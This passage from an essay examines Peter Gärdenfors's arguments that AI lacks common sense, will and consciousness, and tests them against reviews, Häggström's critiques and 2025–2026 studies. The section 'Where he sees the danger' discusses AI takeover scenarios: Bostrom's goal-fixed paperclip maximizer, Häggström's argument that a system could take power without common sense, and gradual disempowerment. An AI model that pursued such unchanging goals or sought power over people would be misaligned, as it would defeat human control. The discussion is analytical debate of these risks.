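His replacement in the book is *förnuft*, a Swedish word for both reason and good sense, which the interview translates as "common sense". According to Bergström, Gärdenfors wants to ask how, if at all, one can compare the *förnuft* of people and artificial systems. Hedlund explains that, for Gärdenfors, people are sensible given the conditions in which early humans lived, but not by theories of perfect rationality, because they use rules of thumb and settle for what is good enough. On this view, good judgment, or *fronesis*, is the ability to solve a problem in a unique situation by weighing knowledge and values together, using both reason and feeling. A self-driving car may need some form of this judgment to decide whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road.

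Bergström accepts this part of the book and agrees with Gärdenfors that AI programs and robots lack the kind of good sense that people show in skilled craftwork and in judgment. He also reports, without objecting, that Gärdenfors repeats his point from *Sans* about dopamine and oxytocin, this time to argue that comparing the brain to a computer is obsolete.

Häggström had attacked the notion of common sense before ChatGPT existed. In his blog post *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021), he criticizes the habit of pointing to some silly failure and concluding that AGI must be far away. His example is an AI system that was supposed to keep a television camera on the ball during a football match but followed a linesman's bald head instead. Häggström objects that "common sense" tends to be a label for any ability in which people still outperform AI. Until AGI arrives,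 there will by definition be something that people do better, which somebody can call common sense, so such failures are compatible with AGI being either near or far off. He adds that an AI could just as well point to chess as proof that humans lack common sense.

Häggström (2022) published a book chapter under the same title, and in the 2023 essay he suggests avoiding the term. He also argues there that if a model gives more silly answers than a person, this shows at most a difference of degree. Even the size of that difference depends on who picks the tasks, since he could beat GPT-4 or lose to it depending on the set chosen.

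He does not name Gärdenfors here, and the criticism only partly applies to him. Gärdenfors describes judgment without reference to machines, and he thinks people fall short of his standard, which they could not do if the term just meant "whatever people still do better". Bergström quotes him as writing that with our limited *förnuft* we can understand neither the world nor ourselves, which Bergström considers exaggerated.

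His choice of examples is more open to criticism. Gärdenfors warns in the interview that we are easily impressed by the problems a system solves and forget all those it cannot solve. It is just as easy to focus on the failures and forget the successes, and his toddler, crow and pilot all come from areas where the living creature was ahead. These examples can show that AI systems lacked certain abilities in 2024, but to show that they lack common sense as such, he would have to say beforehand which unfamiliar tasks count and accept the result if a machine managed them.

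### How firm the answer is

The Lund University interview gives the short answer to the book's question as no, "at least not in the way humans think". Hedlund also begins with a no but adds that Gärdenfors does not consider the matter so clear-cut. According to Bergström, the book's position is that the question has no definite answer, because it depends on what one means by "think". Gärdenfors sees no decisive argument for or against AI being able to reach people's general competence.

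Most of this is consistent, since one can hold that present systems do not think as people do and still have no proof about future ones. Hedlund's review also includes Landgrebe and Smith's stronger conclusion that human intelligence is too complex to model mathematically. In *Sans*, Gärdenfors had found that conclusion probable but unproved. Bergström's account of the book fits this earlier caution better than Hedlund's does.

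The accounts do conflict on consciousness. The interview presents it as a plain fact that a computer, unlike an animal, has no consciousness or intention, and Hedlund likewise reports that AI systems lack consciousness. But Bergström cites a passage in which Gärdenfors says that we have no idea how consciousness arises and therefore do not know how to decide whether an AI has it. Gärdenfors defines will as requiring consciousness, so if nobody can tell whether a machine is conscious, he cannot argue that it has no will because it lacks consciousness. To reach that conclusion, he would have to rely entirely on the other half of his definition, motivation. The same uncertainty affects the comparison with the rats.

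Bergström does not draw this conclusion, but has other complaints about the chapter on consciousness. Gärdenfors distinguishes core consciousness, which gives us experiences of the world and of what happens to us, from self-consciousness. He says these experiences, mixed with memories, produce the sense of a continuous self. Bergström objects that Gärdenfors inconsistently describes consciousness as both giving us the experiences and consisting of them. If consciousness is just the experiences, it changes whenever they do, which raises the question of whether a person has a different consciousness, or even a different self, at different times.

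Bergström next objects to the statement that we experience only the world as it is for us and never the "world in itself". He agrees that the brain constructs the world we experience, but he does not think this makes it unreal. He sees no reason to believe in a second world behind it, since the world that science tries to describe is the one we live in and observe. This objection also bears on Häggström's use of Kant in the dispute about grounding, though Häggström could drop Kant and still say that the senses are only another channel of information.

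Gärdenfors appears to think that evolution favoured having experiences, and being aware of them, because this lets us realise that others have them too, which helps us live together. Bergström replies that bees and ants, as far as we know, manage a social life without experiences. Gärdenfors could answer that ants do not have to guess what other ants believe, as people constantly do with each other. But he would still need to explain why such guessing must involve experience, especially since Hedlund reports that he accepts that language models can simulate empathy.

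Bergström also asks how Gärdenfors knows that consciousness can affect matter, when he himself notes that many researchers believe it cannot. The answer matters for the evolutionary account because natural selection can favour experiences for their usefulness only if they affect what an animal does.

Bergström also criticises the opposing side. Of the five theories of consciousness in the book, he singles out the one popular among AI researchers, that consciousness is a certain kind of computation, as completely crazy. Computers can hold conversations and play chess, he says, but behaviour is not the same as experience. This is a good reason not to infer consciousness from conversation, but it doesn't rule out that some computations produce experience.

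### Chatbots that apologise

Gärdenfors thinks people are far too quick to see minds in machines. They name their robot lawnmowers, feel sorry for four-legged robots and say that a slow computer is "thinking". In the Lund University interview, he says that people read too much into the behaviour of their pets and "far too much into that of robots", and that they chat with ChatGPT as if it were human. He blames users for this, saying that "we are too uncritical".

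The pet in the interview's example is a dog that looks guilty. The dog does not understand guilt, but it reacts to its owner's posture and mood and shows submission to avoid a conflict. The owner correctly sees that something is going on in the dog but mistakes it for guilt.

On 29 September 2024 Gärdenfors took part in a panel on chatbots' apologies at the Gothenburg Book Fair. The programme, Bokmässan's *AI ber om ursäkt* (2024) (AI apologises), lists him with the philosopher Dorna Behdadi, Julia Ravanis, a writer and doctoral student in the history of technology, and Jonas Ivarsson, a professor of informatics and education. The journalist Mattias Hagberg moderated. The organisers started from the idea that AI reflects the morals and etiquette of the society around it. They asked whether this means it deserves praise and blame, or whether a machine would first need agency of its own.

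A person who apologises sincerely admits a fault, regrets it and usually means to do better. A language model has learned from text in which apologies follow complaints, and from people who preferred polite answers, so it can produce the right words whether or not anything in it corresponds to regret. According to Gärdenfors's account of will and emotion, nothing in the model corresponds to regret, and the blame for a harmful answer belongs to the people who made or used the system. The apology may still be useful, because if the model then corrects its mistake, the user gets part of what an apology is for.

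Gärdenfors warns that people exaggerate what their pets understand, but the pets may still understand something. He himself credits animals with a good deal of understanding. Similarly, our tendency to humanise machines is a reason to distrust our first impression of a chatbot, but it does not settle what the chatbot can do.

### Where he sees the danger

Gärdenfors does not expect AI to seize power. Bergström reports him as saying that nobody in the field has a clear idea how to build a superintelligent program or recognise one. According to the Lund University interview, AI systems also depend entirely on humans, who could stop them by switching them off or refusing to cooperate.

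His other argument is that a takeover would require something like a will. Hedlund explains it with Nick Bostrom's story of a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which finds ways to turn everything into them. Bostrom assumes that the goal never changes. Gärdenfors answers that a robot with any kind of will must be able to abandon a goal it has repeatedly failed to reach. This is a reasonable point about the word "will", but it does little to make the machine in the story less dangerous. That machine is succeeding, and it is dangerous because it never gives up its goal. To pursue that goal, it needs only the ability to find effective means.

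Häggström likewise argues that a system could be dangerous without common sense. His example is Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked places. Human players soon notice that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. An AI system became better at the game than any human, apparently without acquiring that insight. Häggström says that nobody has given a clear argument why an AI could not also outdo humans at a bigger task, such as taking over the world, without common sense. He thinks the important question is which abilities a system would need to take power from people, and he suggests that the use of language may be among the most important.

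Sokoban has fixed rules, and a program can fail at it any number of times and start again. Someone trying to take over the world would face opponents who react and mistakes that are hard to undo, so Gärdenfors's doubts about unfamiliar situations apply more strongly there. The Sokoban example refutes the assumption that outstanding performance always requires common sense, but it doesn't make a takeover likely.

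Gärdenfors sees the danger in how people use AI. In a passage that Bergström quotes, he writes that machines may take over, but if so because people are too stupid, not because AI is too intelligent. His example in the interview is YouTube, where a fairly simple program picks the next video based on the viewer's earlier interests and chooses more and more spectacular ones. He also mentions racist and sexist patterns in training data, which people have to correct, and disinformation, though he notes that fake news exists without AI. He is calmer about jobs, pointing out that electric light put the lamplighters out of work but there are more electricians today than there were lamplighters. That comparison is reassuring only if AI stays as specialised as he believes it is, because a machine that could do most kinds of work could also take many of the new jobs.

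Gärdenfors would rather see developers stop trying to copy human abilities and build systems that complement people by doing what machines do better. Hedlund connects his warning with gradual disempowerment, the idea that people lose control of their societies little by little as they hand over more decisions. Gärdenfors fears that companies and political systems will use AI to steer us, and that we will make ourselves *omyndiga*, the Swedish word for someone who is legally under a guardian. This fear is in tension with his confidence in the off switch, since people who rely on a system for most of their decisions will find it hard to turn off.

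## 2025 and 2026: his claims against newer systems and studies

Gärdenfors made most of his claims about what AI cannot do around the time of his 2024 book, and he was describing the systems of that time. Some claims concern consciousness or will and are very hard to test. Others are about performance, where he says that AI systems cannot go beyond their training data, handle new situations badly, lack causal thinking, have trouble with sarcasm and need human supervision.

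Newer research also bears on his theory of concepts. In *Conceptual Engineering for Engineers (and for Philosophers)*, Gärdenfors (2025) argues that people learn and form concepts extremely efficiently, and that machine learning is not enough to build good systems of concepts. He recommends conceptual spaces, which rely on geometry rather than on "connections between neurons". This contrast would be much weaker if a neural network formed such a geometry by itself.

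### Taste learned from text

Taste is a good test case because language models have never tasted anything and text is a poor record of flavour. People write that grapefruit is bitter, but hardly ever whether chicken is sweeter than cheese. They also leave out the obvious, so "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana".

In *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023), Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert used ratings of 590 foods for sweetness, saltiness, sourness, bitterness, umami and fattiness. Twelve assessors had rated the foods over eight months, after 55 hours of training. The researchers gave GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, sentences such as "apple tastes sweet" and recorded the probability it assigned to the last word. They ranked foods with a higher probability as sweeter, then compared this ranking with the assessors' using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and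 0 when they are unrelated.

The largest version of GPT-3 reached 0.55 for sweetness and 0.63 for saltiness, but only 0.27 for bitterness. It made some large errors, ranking cooked green cabbage as the 49th sweetest food, where the assessors ranked it 512th, and fruit cake 265th, where they ranked it 41st. A model at least a hundred times smaller, with extra training on everyday properties of things, reached 0.69 for sweetness. GPT-3's poor results may therefore be due as much to how it was asked as to what it had learned.

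In *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*, Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) read the taste directly from the model's vectors. They gave the model a short prompt about a "food item banana" and took the vector it computed at the end. They did the same for the phrase "a very sweet food". They measured the banana's sweetness by the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. In an invented example with two coordinates instead of thousands, the phrase has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the banana (0.8, 0.6) and the cucumber (1, 0). The banana counts as sweeter because it scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while the cucumber scores 0.6. The phrase describes a prototype, and the direction of its vector serves as a quality dimension.

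At first, Llama 3, a small model from Meta, ordered only 53.5 per cent of the food pairs correctly, averaged over the six dimensions, when guessing would get 50 per cent. It did poorly because vectors for general phrases lay in a different part of the space from vectors for particular foods. Kumar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write a training set of 123 properties, such as "long river". Each property came with seven examples, which for "long river" included the Nile and the Amazon, and four descriptions that did not fit, such as "short river". Training moved the right description closer to the average of the seven examples and the wrong ones further away. The penalty was again −ln p, where p now measured how strongly the model favoured the right description among the five.

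Accuracy rose to 72.4 per cent. Adding human ratings of rocks, odours and music to the training raised it only to 72.6 per cent. Training on a list of 123 general properties could hardly have given Llama 3 the information about how 590 foods taste, so most of it must have been in the model already.

For sweetness, the scores correlated at 0.75 with the assessors' average ratings. The model did well at the extremes and worse in between. It greatly overrated coffee with sugar and underrated cola. It may have given too much weight to the word "sugar", since the method also relied too much on shared words when Kumar and colleagues tried it on questions about recipes.

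These experiments test one dimension at a time, and mostly whether the order is right. Gärdenfors's theory also requires that distances in the whole space match how similar things seem to people. Kumar and colleagues expect a space built from the six taste dimensions to predict people's similarity judgments better than the original vectors do, but they leave testing this to future work.

In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models definitions and found that the models could infer the concepts being defined. But in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) tested direction, distance and topology (for example, whether one area lies inside another) and found clear limitations, including when models had to combine these concepts. Space is one of the first things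 a child learns about by moving around, so this result fits Gärdenfors's view better than the result on taste does.

Gärdenfors ties the meaning of words to perception and memory, so for him a sweetness scale recovered from other people's written reports would not ground the word "sweet". People who are blind from birth can likewise learn from others that orange is close to red, but most of us would say that they do not know what the colours look like.

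Still, the recovered scale shares some of the structure of taste, and to that extent it is what Gärdenfors calls an intrinsic representation. To deny that the model understands "sweet", he therefore has to argue that the model acquired this structure in the wrong way, because he can no longer say that it has only patterns of words.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, put less weight on the route. They call the view that models merely imitate "increasingly untenable", given what researchers have found inside them. They say a model has conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions in its vector space and learns how they connect. A direction for sweetness looks like a candidate for such a feature, although Kumar and colleagues had to train the model further before they could use it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in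 *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes of this kind to deeper disagreements about language and cognition, and a more accurate taste scale would not settle those.

### New situations and causal thinking

Gärdenfors's claim that AI systems cope badly with new situations is easier to check, and results from ARC-AGI-3 strongly support it. The test consists of small computer games without instructions. Players must work out by trial and error what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

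In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Changing the setup raised Astra's score by almost 30 points, so the perfect score depends on both the model and the setup. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

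In the Lund University interview, Gärdenfors says that a system can easily get top scores on IQ tests if it has trained on similar material. He could reply the same way about ARC-AGI-3. Developers knew from March onwards what kind of games it contains, and if they trained their models on similar ones, the games were less new to the models in November. But pilots also train for emergencies in simulators, and we still credit them with judgment when they land a damaged plane. The claim stays testable only if someone keeps inventing kinds of tests that no developer has seen and measures how long people stay ahead on each.

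The games also require a simple form of causal thinking. A player who presses a key and sees a door open has to work out whether pressing the key opened it or it would have opened anyway, and can find out by pressing again. A model that solves such games is learning from the effects of its own actions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has no causal thinking at all. But the games have few objects and exact rules, and they include neither of Gärdenfors's examples, bending a wire and biting a friend who then gets angry.

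Language may supply some of what the games leave out. Lupyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that a language contains abstractions that a culture has developed over many generations. They conclude that a powerful enough learner, biological or artificial, picks up a compressed model of the world from it, including many of the causal structures that support human thought. Their argument, which they do not test experimentally, explains how a system could learn that glass breaks without dropping any.

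Researchers can test causal thinking in text as well, as long as the model cannot have read the answer. Suppose a switch in an invented machine starts both a pump and a lamp, so the lamp is always on when the pump runs. If somebody smashes the lamp, anyone who understands the causes knows that the pump will keep running, while someone who relies on the correlation expects it to stop. One correct answer would be weak evidence, but if a model kept answering correctly as the testers changed the objects and connections, it would be hard to argue that it was just repeating its training text.

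ARC-AGI-3 cannot test whether a model recognizes sarcasm, because it has no speakers. A tester could instead put the same remark in different stories, so that the model cannot rely on the remark's wording alone. For example, "Lovely weather" is sincere in a story about a sunny picnic and sarcastic in one about a flooded tent. If a model reliably distinguished sincere from sarcastic remarks across many new stories, Gärdenfors would have to give up the claim that sarcasm is particularly difficult for AI, but he could still claim that the model has no idea what it is like to sit in the tent.

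### Creativity and the Riemann hypothesis

Gärdenfors's claim that training data limit the creativity of AI systems now has to be weighed against a mathematical proof found with AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

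No training text contained this proof, because nobody had proved the result before. Gärdenfors's claim is therefore false if he means that a system can only repeat or slightly vary what it has read. If he means that everything a system does starts from what it has learned, Häggström's reply applies, because the same is true of people.

The proof does not refute a narrower claim about creativity, that an AI system would not have chosen the problem or the first line of attack by itself. Alpöge guided the approach, and says in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check whether an attempt has succeeded.

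Before the Riemann proof, the sociologist of science Harry Collins wrote in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, including ones that people cannot make. He calls a space closed if it has fixed rules or clean data, as in chess and mathematics. He thinks frontier science is different because scientists must first agree on what counts as data and invent words for problems nobody foresaw. They do this as members of a community, to which a language model does not belong.

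*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) uses Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces to distinguish searching a space from changing it, and presents changing it as the mark of open-ended intelligence. For example, Newton's distinction between mass and weight gave physicists a new dimension. By this standard, the question about the Riemann proof is whether it introduced concepts that mathematicians will go on to use. Lean can certify that every step is valid, but not that an idea is fruitful, so people who study the proof will have to judge that.

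### Steering a body

Gärdenfors thinks that intelligence starts with a body and that language comes late. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the firm Artificial Analysis describes a test that reversed this order. The firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

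In their essay from about 1993, Gärdenfors and Balkenius compared AI research to building a chimney without a house. Here the chimney was of some use in building the house, because a system that had learned mainly from language and pictures could apply part of what it had learned to moving arms and legs. That would be surprising if knowledge of the physical world came only from living in a body. But the system failed in 39 out of 100 attempts, and it was tested in a simulator, which is easier to handle than a real kitchen.

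The test also leaves out the bodily needs that, in Gärdenfors's view, motivate animals. The simulated humanoid has no needs, and Astra loses nothing when it falls over. An engineer could add a battery that runs down and train the model to recharge it. Gärdenfors would then have to say whether a low battery could ever be a need in his sense or would always be only another number.

### Mammograms and supervision

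Gärdenfors wants people to supervise the programs that examine mammograms, in case an image is unusual. A Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women compared radiologists who used AI with pairs of radiologists who did not. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for those without, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

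The trial supports the arrangement Gärdenfors recommends, in which machines complement people, but it does not test his reason for recommending it. Radiologists took part in both groups, so the trial did not measure how the program would have done alone, or whether the radiologists corrected its errors on unusual images. Finding out would require comparing the program alone with the program and a radiologist together, with separate results for rare cases.

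In a Swedish talk, Häggström cited two *Nature* studies from another area of medicine, in which an AI system working alone made better diagnoses than doctors given the same task. He noted that both were limited to diagnosis through a text interface, where a doctor cannot examine the patient or notice how they walk into the room. Even so, the studies undermine the assumption that a human supervisor always improves the result. If doctors are wrong more often than the system, overruling it will sometimes make things worse, and the case for supervision then depends on whether people can recognise when the system is wrong.

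### The discussion in *Svensk filosofi*

By autumn 2026, some Swedish writers had moved on from whether language models understand to what is left for people to do. An article published in July in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* prompted this shift. In *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (Should philosophers use more AI?), published in the online magazine *Svensk filosofi*, Svensson (2026) reported that Simon Goldstein had let Claude write the whole article, with the journal's knowledge, and asked what philosophical research is for if an AI can do it.

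Jakob Stenseke, a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought she had understated the problem. In *Välkommen till singulariteten!* (Welcome to the singularity!), Stenseke (2026) calls it a naive illusion to say that AI can do one thing but never another, after its successes in Go, protein folding and mathematics. He expects philosophers first to test whether AI is better at their subject, then to spend their time checking what it writes, and finally to live like monks who try to understand ideas they could not have produced. He considers one possible exception, though he would not dare hope for too much from it. Philosophy often raises new questions instead of answering old ones, and this may require having a world of one's own to doubt.

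Andreas Tranvik, a doctoral student in literature at Lund University, objects to the prophecy and to the view of knowledge behind it. In *Kunskap är mänskligt!* (Knowledge is human!), Tranvik (2026) writes that knowledge differs from information because individuals with their own bodies and voices carry it in particular social settings. In his view, language models are by nature indifferent to truth, and their spread has filled research with references to works that do not exist.

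Neither Tranvik nor Stenseke is answering Gärdenfors, but Tranvik's emphasis on bodies and social settings is close to Gärdenfors's and faces a similar difficulty. In his closing reply, *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten* (Knowledge can remain human, even in the singularity), Stenseke (2026) agrees that knowledge as we know it depends on people with bodies and feelings, but adds that it should also explain the world and help us live in it. He argues that if it mattered only that human beings hold and share a belief, it would make no difference whether they believed that the earth is flat.
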